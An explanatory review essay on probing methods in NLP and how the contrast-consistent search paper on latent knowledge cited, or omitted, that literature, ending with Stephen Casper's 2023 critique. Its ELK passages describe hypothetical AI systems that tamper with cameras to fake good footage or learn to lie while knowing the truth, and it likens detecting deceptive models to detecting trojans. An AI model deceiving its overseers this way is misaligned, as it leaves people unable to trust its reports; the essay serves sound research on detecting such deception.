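# How papers on latent knowledge in language models cited the NLP probing literature, 2022 to 2025

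## What NLP researchers knew about probing by 2022

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network's activations contain. Activations are the lists of numbers the network computes between input and output. A researcher trains a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from the activations alone. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain information about that property. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have used probes since about 2016, mostly to study how much grammar a language model learns.

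In December 2022 AI safety researchers began using probes to study a different question, whether a language model internally represents a statement as true or false regardless of what it writes. What they were looking for is usually called latent knowledge. Critics later complained publicly that some of the new papers overlooked what NLP researchers had already learned about misreading probes. By 2022 there was a good deal of this earlier work to cite, and readers need to know it to judge the complaint.

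### Probes and diagnostic classifiers

A language model splits text into words or pieces of words and assigns each one a vector, typically a list of several hundred numbers or more. Each layer then recomputes these vectors based on the surrounding words. NLP papers call the vectors representations. Most of the experiments below used representations from ELMo or BERT, two language models released in 2018.

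Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines probing in terms of an original model *f* and the vector *f_l(x)* that it computes at layer *l* for an input *x*. The researcher starts with inputs that already carry labels *z* for the property of interest, such as sentences in which linguists have marked each word's part of speech. After running the sentences through *f* and storing the vectors, the researcher trains a classifier *g*, called the probe, to predict *z* from *f_l(x)* and tests it on sentences it has not seen. The model *f* stays frozen, so training changes only the weights of *g*. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, give the usual rationale that all the learning happens in the probe, so if the probe is too weak to work out the task by itself, the information must have been in the vectors.

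The weakest probe in common use is the linear probe, which multiplies the vector by one weight matrix and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds one or more hidden layers between the vector and the scores, and can learn patterns that a linear probe cannot.

Belinkov dates the first studies that fit this description to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues predicted grammatical and semantic properties from static word vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. Adi and colleagues (a 2016 preprint, published in 2017) tested whether a classifier could recover a sentence's length, words and word order from a vector for the whole sentence. Conneau and colleagues (2018) assembled a larger suite of such tasks, including tense and the depth of the syntactic tree. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018) trained probes on recurrent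 and recursive networks to test hypotheses about how the networks process nested structure. An earlier workshop version of their paper, from 2016, has "Diagnostic classifiers" in its title, a term that was a common name for probes for some years.

Alain and Bengio (2016) independently developed the same idea in computer vision, using what they called linear classifier probes. Their paper became a standard reference for probing in general. This complicates any count of citations to NLP work, because a paper that cites only Alain and Bengio cites the method but none of the work linguists did with it.

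Early probing researchers disagreed about what a good score meant. Adi and colleagues took a probe's failure as evidence that the vector did not encode the property, or at least not in a useful form. Hupkes and colleagues thought that a linear probe would find features the network uses, and warned that a more complex probe might find features the network does not use. Belinkov observes that these papers often left words like "quality", "readability" and "usability" undefined. Much of the later literature consists of attempts to distinguish these meanings.

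### Control tasks and selectivity

Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared them instead to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their material. They worried that a probe with enough parameters and labelled examples can learn any task from a representation that loses no information, so a high score might reflect little more than the probe's own learning. Zhang and Bowman (2018) had already found that probes on an untrained network with random weights tagged parts of speech almost as accurately as probes on a trained one. The gap widened only when they reduced the probes' training data.

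Hewitt and Liang's answer was the control task. Take part-of-speech tagging with its 45 tags. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one tag at random, following the overall frequencies of the tags, and assign it to every occurrence of that word regardless of context. "Cat" might come out as a preposition everywhere. Nothing about English grammar predicts such labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word from its vector and remembering which tag goes with it. On words that were missing from the training data it can only guess. The measure that follows is a subtraction:

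$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The experiments used the first contextual layer of ELMo and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of hand-annotated English sentences. These are the part-of-speech results for a linear probe and for an MLP with one hidden layer:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
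| Linear, default settings | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, with 0.4 dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| MLP, with 0.4 dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear, rank cut to 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

In the table, the MLP beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on grammar but by 21.6 points on memorising random tags, which is a good reason to distrust the extra 0.1. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not improve the MLP's selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 did, with almost no loss of accuracy. A linear probe can memorise too, since the one in the table gets 71.2% of the random tags right.

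On a harder task, finding each word's grammatical head in the sentence, the MLP scored 92.3% on the real version and 93.0% on the random one, a selectivity of −0.7. Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe for pairs of words, a bilinear one, reached only 89.0% on the real version. They took the gap between the two probes as a sign that ELMo encodes some syntactic information in a form that simple probes miss, so they did not dismiss MLPs for this task.

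Selectivity could also change a conclusion about the language model. Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer did better than its second at part-of-speech tagging, and the linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer (97.2%, against 96.6% on the second). But its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe uses it. An untrained network scored 96.3%, so on accuracy alone the second layer looks hardly better than random weights, but the untrained network's selectivity was only 20.6.

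NLP researchers went on using Hewitt and Liang's check. Starace and colleagues, for example, reported 96% on real tags and 63% on random ones before drawing any conclusions from their own probe. But the check relies on the same word appearing many times, and Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend it to properties of whole sentences. Truth is such a property, so a researcher probing for it could not simply have copied the check.

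### Information-theoretic probing

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the question that control tasks were supposed to answer. If probing measures how much information a representation holds about a property, they argued, then the natural quantity is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a property *T* (the tag) and a representation *R* (the vector),

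$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where *H(T)* is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the vector and *H(T | R)* is what remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term exactly, because the true probabilities are unknown. A probe's average loss on test data (its cross-entropy) gives an estimate that is too high in expectation, and the excess shrinks as the probe's predictions approach the true probabilities. Every probe therefore yields a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe yields a tighter one. On this view a researcher should always take the best-performing probe available, however complex, and "did the representation encode it or did the probe learn it?" is a false choice.

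The same framework has an awkward consequence. Let *S* be the sentence and BERT(*S*) the sequence of vectors that BERT computes from it. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that processing a signal can lose information about something else but never add any. So

$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\text{BERT}(S))$$

Now assume that BERT never gives two different sentences exactly the same vectors. Pimentel and colleagues think this a mild assumption, since the vectors are real-valued and an exact coincidence has essentially no chance of happening. In principle, then, one can run the process backwards and recover the sentence from its vectors. That recovery is itself a kind of processing, so the inequality applies to it too:

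$$I(T;\text{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;\text{BERT}^{-1}(\text{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S)$$

Together, the two lines imply that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text, and no experiment is needed to establish this. Similarly, an encrypted file contains everything in the original for anyone with the key. The proof doesn't depend on BERT having learned anything, because it applies to any network that keeps distinct inputs distinct, which can include an untrained one.

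Most people who probe a network want to know whether the information is there in a convenient form, rather than whether it is there in this sense. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and call the missing notion "ease of extraction", but leave others to define it. Their experiments compare BERT with a simpler baseline using what they call a control function, which removes the context from a vector and keeps only the identity of the word. The gain is the information in the full vector minus the information left after the context is removed. For English part-of-speech tags, the starting uncertainty was 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT left 0.23 bits and a probe on fastText, a set of static word vectors, left 0.39, so the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the starting uncertainty. BERT beat fastText on this task in only five of eleven languages. For Turkish the gain was −0.13 bits, which is impossible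 in theory but occurred because, with finite training data, the probe on BERT was further from perfect than the probe on fastText.

That negative number shows how far the theorem is from practice. A 2021 follow-up, *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, objects that the mutual-information argument needs a probe that matches the true distribution. It replaces mutual information with a Bayesian version for an observer who has limited data and possibly the wrong model. The data-processing inequality does not hold for this version, so a network can make more information available than its input does.

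Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a workable measure of ease in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, a month before Pimentel and colleagues posted their paper. In their example, Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels. The measure is the number of bits she must send for Bob to know every label. If the vectors have a clear structure that lines up with the labels, a short message is enough. Otherwise, she has to spell out a complicated rule or send the labels more or less one by one.

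In the online version of the measure, Alice sends the labels in blocks. Suppose there are *n* examples and *K* possible labels, and the blocks end at examples *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on up to *t_S* = *n*. She sends the first block with no help from any model, at log₂*K* bits per label. Alice and Bob then both train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, and go on like this until the data run out. The total is

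$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where *p* with subscript θ_i is the probe after training on the first *t_i* examples, the *x* are vectors and the *y* are labels. A label to which the probe gave a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.15 bits, and one to which it gave 0.5 costs a full bit. A probe that catches on early makes most of the data cheap. In the experiments the first block was 0.1% of the data and the training set roughly doubled at each step.

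There is a second version, the variational code, in which Alice pays for the probe directly:

$$L = KL(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\left[D(\theta)\right], \qquad D(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights, given a prior α that both sides agreed on beforehand and a distribution β that training produces. The second is the number of bits needed to send the labels once Bob has the probe. *D(θ)* is the total for all *n* labels under a probe with weights θ, and the formula averages it over β. An elaborate probe can still reach high accuracy under this measure, but the bits needed to describe it count toward the total.

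Voita and Titov tried both codes on Hewitt and Liang's control task, using an MLP with two hidden layers. On ELMo's lowest layer, which carries no context, accuracy was misleadingly higher on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The variational code needed 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones, and the online code needed 173 and 302. The paper's text describes the codes for the random tags as twice as long, but the ratios in its table are between 1.6 and 1.8. On the next layer up, the variational code needed 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings on the lowest layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while description length was never shorter for them. Unlike selectivity, description length doesn't require searching for a probe of the right size first.

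### Disputes over the controls

Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probing needs baselines but objected to the control task that Hewitt and Liang had built. The task gives each word a single label, so "love", which can be a noun or a verb in English, is only ever one of them in the control. They argued that a task without this ambiguity hardly resembles language. The best possible solution to it is a lookup table, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues asked why anyone would want that, since knowing a language involves a lot of memorising. One could reply that Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of a score was due to the representation and how much to the probe, rather than to model linguistic competence, and for that they needed to measure the probe's capacity to memorise because it could distort the result.

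Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, took Hewitt and Liang's side on the main point with Pimentel and colleagues' own equations. Rearranged, these give the probe's loss as

$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + KL(p \,\|\, q)$$

where *p* is the true distribution of the tags given the vectors and *q* is the probe's version of it. A low loss can come from a representation rich in information (the middle term) or from a probe that has learned the task well (the last term). The dichotomy is real after all.

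Zhu and Rudzicz also claimed that the two rival criteria, selectivity and the gain from a control function, are nearly the same. If selectivity is measured by loss instead of accuracy, each criterion differs from the true information gain by the difference between two KL terms, and with perfect randomisation these two errors differ only by irrelevant constants. Belinkov later reported this as near-equivalence in both theory and experiment. The theoretical result calls for some caution because the original controls are not perfectly random. Hewitt and Liang's labels follow from the identity of the word, and Pimentel and colleagues' control function deliberately preserves that identity. The experimental agreement is weak. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe configurations by each criterion and found rank correlations of 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They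 call this high agreement because it matches two comparison correlations, between accuracy and loss under the same control, but those are also weak, at between 0.06 and 0.18.

In *Probing via Prompting* (July 2022), Li, Cotterell and Sachan raised a further objection. They tested the premise that only the probe can learn a control task, which implies that control accuracy should not depend on which representation the probe reads. They ran the random-tag task on GPT-2 and then on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Control accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7% with an MLP probe, from 48.8% to 35.8% with a linear probe, and from 74.5% to 7.7% with their own method, which replaces the probe with a trained prefix to the model's input. So control accuracy depends on the representation too. Hewitt and Liang had in a sense already relied on this when they compared ELMo's layers, because they argued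 that some layers make words easier to recognise. But the objection does rule out treating selectivity as a score for the probe alone, and comparing it across different models on that basis.

### Amnesic probing

These refinements all concern what a probe can extract from a representation. A probe cannot show whether the model uses the extracted property, because probing does not involve the model's output.

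Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) showed that probes can find information in a model that the model did not need for its task. According to Belinkov's summary, they built training sets in which every example had the same value for some linguistic property, so that the property could not help a model with the task. This is like training a model only on past-tense sentences and then testing whether its vectors distinguish past from present. Probes could still learn to predict the property, so a probe's success is not in itself evidence of how the model performs its task.

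In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed a direct test, which is to remove the property from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They removed it with iterative nullspace projection, an algorithm Ravfogel and colleagues had published the same year.

1. Collect the vectors for a large set of words, with a label for the property on each one.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the label. Its weight matrix *W* picks out the directions in the vector space that it relies on.
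3. Project every vector onto the nullspace of *W*, the set of directions that *W* ignores. With a single weight vector *w*, this means subtracting from each activation its component along *w*. Afterwards *W* applied to any of the vectors gives zero, so this classifier can no longer tell the labels apart.
4. Train a new linear classifier on the projected vectors. It will often succeed, because the same information is usually present along other directions too. Project those away as well.
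5. Stop when a fresh classifier does no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the commonest label.

The model then finishes its computation with the cleaned vectors. Elazar and colleagues did this at the last layer of BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the right word.

Deleting directions does damage whatever they stand for, and so the experiment needs a control of its own. For each property Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of directions at random. Only the difference between the two drops counts as evidence that the model uses the property. They added a second check, in which they handed the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its final step. If performance recovered, the removal had not destroyed much besides the property. The main results were these:

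| Property | Probe accuracy (majority guess), % | Directions removed | Word prediction before, % | After random removal, % | After removing the property, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
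| Start of phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The paper's point is clearest in the bottom two rows. A linear probe finds the start and end of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, far above guessing, but BERT predicts words slightly better once that information is removed. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage that removal caused. In the top row, only about five points of the 87-point fall can be attributed to dependency labels, because the algorithm had to remove 738 of the 768 dimensions to erase them, and removing 738 random directions does nearly as much damage. Without this random control, the fall would look like proof that BERT depends heavily on the labels. The evidence of dependence is convincing for coarse part of speech, where targeted removal caused a loss of 32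 points and random removal a loss of about 4.

Elazar and colleagues are right to hedge their result on phrase boundaries. It holds for the last layer when the word to be predicted is visible in the input, which makes the task close to copying. When they hid the word, as in BERT's own training, removing phrase boundaries reduced accuracy slightly, by 0.8 points for starts and 1.5 for ends, somewhat more than random removal did. Removal from the middle layers had a larger effect than removal from the last one. The safe reading is that BERT does not need this information at the last layer, though it may need it earlier. The method also erases only what a linear classifier can find, and it can remove correlated features too. Later layers sometimes recovered a property that had been removed from an early layer.

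Other experiments gave mixed results. Belinkov's review contrasts the amnesic result with an earlier one by Giulianelli and colleagues (2018), who nudged a model's activations in the direction indicated by a probe and found that the model became better at matching verbs to their subjects. In that case the probe had found something the model uses. Li and colleagues applied the amnesic idea to GPT-2 by deleting the attention heads (components that move information between words) that mattered most for each property, and probe accuracy again failed to predict importance. Their evidence is limited, because deleting the heads for the most important property raised the model's loss by 4.22, while deleting the same number of random heads raised it by 3.52. Together, these studies suggest that a model uses only some of the properties a probe can decode, and that researchers have to intervene on the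 model to find out which, because probe accuracy is a poor guide.

### Belinkov's review

Researchers could learn the lessons of these papers from one short article, Belinkov's review, which *Computational Linguistics* accepted on 8 September 2021, fifteen months before the first latent-knowledge paper. The review covers the early probing studies, Alain and Bengio, control tasks, control functions, description length, amnesic probing and Belinkov's work with Ravichander and Hovy. It explains what each one does and describes most of them in a single notation.

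Belinkov adds two cautions that fall outside the four lines of work. First, a probe is trained on a particular dataset, which represents the property being studied only imperfectly. Second, the researcher must choose that property in advance, so probing can find only properties that someone has chosen to label.

Belinkov closes by advising researchers to set lower and upper bounds for the probe's score. They should use control tasks for properties of words and control datasets, like those of Ravichander and colleagues, for properties of sentences. They should also measure the probe's complexity if they claim that a property is easy to extract, and intervene on the activations if they claim that the model uses it. Belinkov asks researchers to take the known shortcomings into account, but does not ask every study to run every check.

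## December 2022 to February 2023: contrast-consistent search and the first complaint

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), from UC Berkeley and Peking University, was the first paper to probe language models for latent knowledge. It introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that trains a probe to separate true statements from false ones without labels showing which are which. AI safety researchers discussed the paper widely, and two months later one of them complained publicly that it ignored earlier work on probing.

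### The problem

Suppose engineers train a model to predict what a set of cameras will show, then use its predictions to pick actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. To predict the footage correctly, the model has to take the tampering into account, so in some sense it "knows" about it, but nobody watching the footage would. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a short explainer on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, uses this example to pose the open problem of how to train the model to report what it knows about events off screen.

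Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had set out the problem in a report of the same name, usually shortened to ELK. Training the model on people's answers to questions about what happened, the obvious approach, may not make it report its latent knowledge, because people judge by the footage. A model that predicted what a person would conclude from the footage would score as well in training as one that reported its latent knowledge. Their answers would differ exactly when someone had tampered with the cameras.

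Burns and colleagues say their problem resembles ELK because both involve getting knowledge out of a model when humans cannot check the answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu approached this theoretically and wanted a solution that would hold in the worst case, while Burns and colleagues wanted one they could test on existing models.

In a language model, false text plays the role of the misleading footage. A model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions. If people instead reward text that looks true to them, the model may learn to make errors they don't notice. Burns and colleagues also imagine a model trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying to each other. Such a model might learn to lie well while still representing internally that it was lying. In all these cases, a researcher who trusts the output will be misled. Training a probe in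 the usual way requires correct labels, which may not exist for questions beyond human ability. Burns and colleagues therefore looked for a method that relies on neither the model's output nor correct labels.

### How CCS works

CCS relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. Few other features of a text are likely to share this logical structure, so CCS searches the model's activations for a direction that behaves this way.

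CCS uses **contrast pairs**. The researcher writes out a yes-no question *q_i*, such as "Are cats mammals?", twice, once with the answer "Yes" (*x_i*⁺) and once with the answer "No" (*x_i*⁻). One text is true and the other is false, but CCS has no information about which. For a film review, the answers might be "Positive" and "Negative". The language model reads both texts, and the researcher stores its activations at the last token, written φ(*x_i*⁺) and φ(*x_i*⁻). As in ordinary probing, the model stays frozen.

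**Normalisation.** The two sets of activations differ in two obvious ways. All the texts in one set end in "Yes" and all those in the other end in "No", which is easy to detect and useless. The researcher therefore normalises each set separately:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) = \frac{\phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+}{\sigma^+}, \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-) = \frac{\phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-}{\sigma^-}$$

where μ⁺ and σ⁺ are the mean and standard deviation of the "Yes" set, dimension by dimension, and μ⁻ and σ⁻ are those of the "No" set. Whatever the word "Yes" contributes equally to every text in its set is part of the mean, and subtracting the mean removes it. Truth survives because Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, so that each answer was right about half the time. If "Yes" had always been correct, the subtraction would have removed truth as well. They report that CCS does not work at all without subtracting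 the means, while dividing by the standard deviations matters less.

**The probe.** A linear probe turns each normalised activation into a number between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that the text is true:

$$p(x) = \sigma\left(\theta^\top \tilde{\phi}(x) + b\right)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and θ and *b* are parameters learned in training. Up to this point, CCS is an ordinary probe.

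**The two losses.** An ordinary probe would now learn from labels. CCS instead penalises the probe for being inconsistent. The probabilities of the two texts in a pair should add up to 1, so the first loss is

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\right]^2$$

A probe could satisfy this by answering 0.5 to everything. The second loss rules that out by requiring at least one of the two probabilities to be close to zero:

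$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

Training minimises the sum of the two losses, averaged over all the pairs. Suppose the probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "Are cats mammals? No" a probability of 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. Giving both a probability of 0.5 would make the consistency loss 0 but the confidence loss 0.25, and giving both 0 would make the confidence loss 0 but the consistency loss 1, so CCS needs both terms. Burns and colleagues trained the probe from ten random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss.

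**Inference.** To answer a question, CCS averages the two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes":

$$\tilde{p}(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p(x_i^+) + (1 - p(x_i^-))\right)$$

In the example this gives 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". But swapping the two probabilities in every pair would leave the loss unchanged, so training could just as well produce a probe that gives the high number to the false text. CCS therefore sorts the questions into two groups without identifying which one is "Yes". Burns and colleagues sketch a solution in an appendix. If two statements fall in opposite groups, "both are true" must be false and "at least one is true" must be true, so the groups the probe puts these combinations in would show which group is which. In their experiments, they instead tried both labellings on each test set and reported the better score.

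That choice somewhat inflates CCS's scores. A probe that was right 35% of the time would be recorded as right 65% of the time, so CCS cannot score below 50%, although the methods it was compared with could.

### What Burns and colleagues found

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six language models on ten standard datasets, covering sentiment, news topics, inference between sentences, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. Most datasets contributed 1,000 examples, 60% of them for training, and each example appeared in about nine differently worded prompts. "True" in these experiments usually means that a label fits a text, for instance that "Positive" correctly describes an Amazon review. Few of the examples are plain factual questions such as "Are cats mammals?"

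Burns and colleagues compare CCS with zero-shot prompting and logistic regression. The zero-shot method asks the model the question and takes the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. A calibrated version shifts the threshold so that the predictions split evenly between the two answers. Logistic regression is a linear probe trained on the same activations as CCS, but with the correct labels, and Burns and colleagues treat its accuracy as an upper bound for CCS.

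| Model | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Logistic regression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.0 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean of the five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| T0 (not in the mean) | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.7 |

The main result is that CCS averages 71.2% accuracy, four points more than calibrated zero-shot at 67.2%. Burns and colleagues attribute this result to six models in the abstract, but the mean covers five. They left out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. T5 accounts for 12.7 of the 20.1 points that the five models' leads add up to, and without it the average lead is under two points. CCS closes about a quarter of the gap between calibrated zero-shot and the supervised probe.

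Still, a probe trained without labels beat the model's own answers on four of five models, which surprised people at the time. CCS also depended less on prompt wording. Its accuracy had an average standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot.

The most important claim for latent knowledge is that CCS finds something other than what the model would say. Burns and colleagues tested this by putting a series of absurdly wrong answers before each question, hoping the model would imitate them. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result is suggestive, but it comes from one model. Burns and colleagues also report in a footnote that a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect, so the odd format may have caused the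 drop, rather than the false answers. The result also depends on which activations are used. CCS held up on those from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the input, but its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on those from the decoder, which writes the output.

A second test is more convincing because it removes almost all useful output. Burns and colleagues took a version of DeBERTa that had only learned to fill in masked words, gave it Amazon reviews with no masked words, and put the label in the middle of the text, where the model's final prediction has little to do with it. CCS scored 93.7%, and a zero-shot method adapted to this setting scored 71.6%. This result shows that the activations can hold much more information than the output at the same position, but it comes from one sentiment dataset, and models represent sentiment well.

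None of the experiments involved a model that was lying. Burns and colleagues say so, and explain that they knew of no suitable test.

### What the paper cites

The inventors of CCS describe its output as "a lightweight probe", and NLP researchers would have recognised it as one. The inventors also list as a requirement that a supervised probe on the same activations could reach high accuracy. For several years, the main subject of the probing literature had been whether a supervised probe's accuracy means anything.

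Nevertheless, the related-work section covers only two topics, zero-shot prompting and truthfulness, with ELK under the second. The March 2024 revision lists 58 references, none of which is a probing paper. It omits Belinkov's review, Alain and Bengio, Hewitt and Liang, both information-theoretic papers, and Elazar and colleagues. The December 2022 version cites no probing papers either. The revision added only one reference, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), who compared pairs of words such as "she" and "he" to find a gender direction in static word vectors. This is the closest reference to probing in the list, and it appears in an appendix on a variant of CCS.

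A lack of NLP knowledge among AI safety researchers probably doesn't explain these citation choices. Dan Klein, the paper's third author, is an NLP researcher, and the reference list includes two papers he co-wrote on prompting and adapting language models, one of them from EMNLP, a leading NLP conference. The datasets and models were also standard in the field. Klein's name on the paper doesn't show that he knew the probing papers in particular or helped choose the references. Burns knew about probes from computer vision. Around the time of publication, he wrote that linear probes were the standard way to evaluate self-supervised vision models. A simpler guess is that the authors saw CCS as a rival to prompting, since both answer questions, and chose their references accordingly.

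Burns and colleagues presented the paper as a poster at ICLR 2023, a major machine learning conference. Its seven keywords include AI alignment, honesty and interpretability, but not probing. The paper's acceptance does not show whether any reviewers asked about the missing literature.

A missing citation matters less if the authors ran the relevant check anyway, and here the record is mixed.

CCS is trained without labels, so it cannot memorise random ones, and Hewitt and Liang's control task doesn't apply. But it could still find something other than truth, because any property that one text in each pair has and the other lacks would satisfy its losses equally well. Burns and colleagues ask in what sense CCS finds truth, and answer partly by training it on one dataset and testing it on another. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across datasets, slightly more than probes trained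 and tested on the same one. They conclude that CCS isn't just learning, say, which label is more often correct in a given dataset. The transfer result addresses Belinkov's warning that a dataset represents a property only imperfectly, but it does less to rule out some other feature that all the datasets share.

Burns and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. CCS often did well with few contrast pairs and sometimes with only one, though results with one pair varied a lot between datasets. They treat this as evidence that the direction is easy to find. Voita and Titov's online code quantifies the same idea, since a probe that needs few examples gets a short description length. Burns and colleagues make a similar argument from two clustering methods. The first takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and splits the pairs along the direction in which these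 differences vary most, which gave an average accuracy of 69.2%. The second searches for a direction with two clear clusters and gave 69.8%. These results support the claim that something truth-like is prominent in the activations, but they also suggest that the consistency losses add only a point or two beyond what the contrast pairs provide.

Burns and colleagues left out two checks. They did not run CCS on a network with random weights, or score random directions, to see what the method would yield when there was nothing to find. Belinkov recommends such a lower bound, and CCS needed one more than most probes because its scoring rule raises every result to at least 50%. Burns and colleagues also did not remove the CCS direction from the activations to see whether the model's answers changed, as in amnesic probing. Without that test, 71.2% accuracy is evidence that information about the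 right answer is present, but it is an interpretation to say that the model "knows" the answer. They come close to acknowledging this when they list as a limitation that CCS requires the model to be actively evaluating whether its input is true, and that it is unclear when models do so.

The table below grades how the paper treats each line of earlier work. "Absent" means the paper does not cite the work, "named" means it cites the work without explanation, "explained" means it says what the work showed, and "used" means it applies the work's method. A comparable check is an experiment that serves the same purpose as a known probing control, whether or not the paper cites that control.

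| Paper | Date and version checked | Diagnostic classifiers | Control tasks | Information-theoretic probing | Amnesic probing | Comparable check run | Omission raised in a public review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues (CCS) | December 2022; revision of March 2024 | Absent (Alain and Bengio also absent) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly: transfer between datasets, accuracy with few training pairs | Yes: Stephen Casper, February 2023 |

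### Casper's complaint

In February 2023 the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper published a long criticism of AI safety researchers who worked on interpretability. He thought they were a small group, concentrated in a few places and connected by friendships and a shared forum, and that they read too little of others' work. He had often heard members of the group advise newcomers to start projects instead of spending much time on the literature. Casper had co-written a 2022 survey of methods for studying the insides of neural networks, and only four of its 21 subsections on methods consisted largely of this group's work.

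Casper then listed ideas that he believed the group had reinvented or renamed. He argued that its work on reverse-engineering networks was a form of program synthesis, a field that already had textbooks. He said other researchers had for years used the term "entanglement" in studying what the group called polysemanticity (single neurons responding to several unrelated things) and superposition (networks representing more concepts than they have dimensions). He considered detecting a deceptive model almost the same technical problem as detecting a trojan, a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a network. CCS was the last item on the list and took up one paragraph.

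Casper called the approach promising and his objections nitpicks. He first objected that the name "contrast-consistent search" hid the method's connection to probing, which "contrastive probing" would have made clear. He pointed out that Burns and colleagues use the word "probe" but do not engage with the probing literature in their related work or citations. He added that others, such as Hoyt and colleagues (2021), had already probed networks without supervision.

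Casper also objected to the term "unsupervised". CCS needs pairs of texts in which one is true and the other false, and he thought this made it self-supervised, the usual term for methods that construct a training signal from the structure of the data. He asked that the names and discussions of related work in future papers not confuse readers or isolate the researchers.

The reference list shows that he was right about the citations. His precedent is less convincing, because he did not describe what Hoyt and colleagues had done. One example of probing without labels would show only that the general idea was not new, and not that anyone had already used the consistency of a statement and its negation to look for truth, which Burns and colleagues claimed as their contribution.

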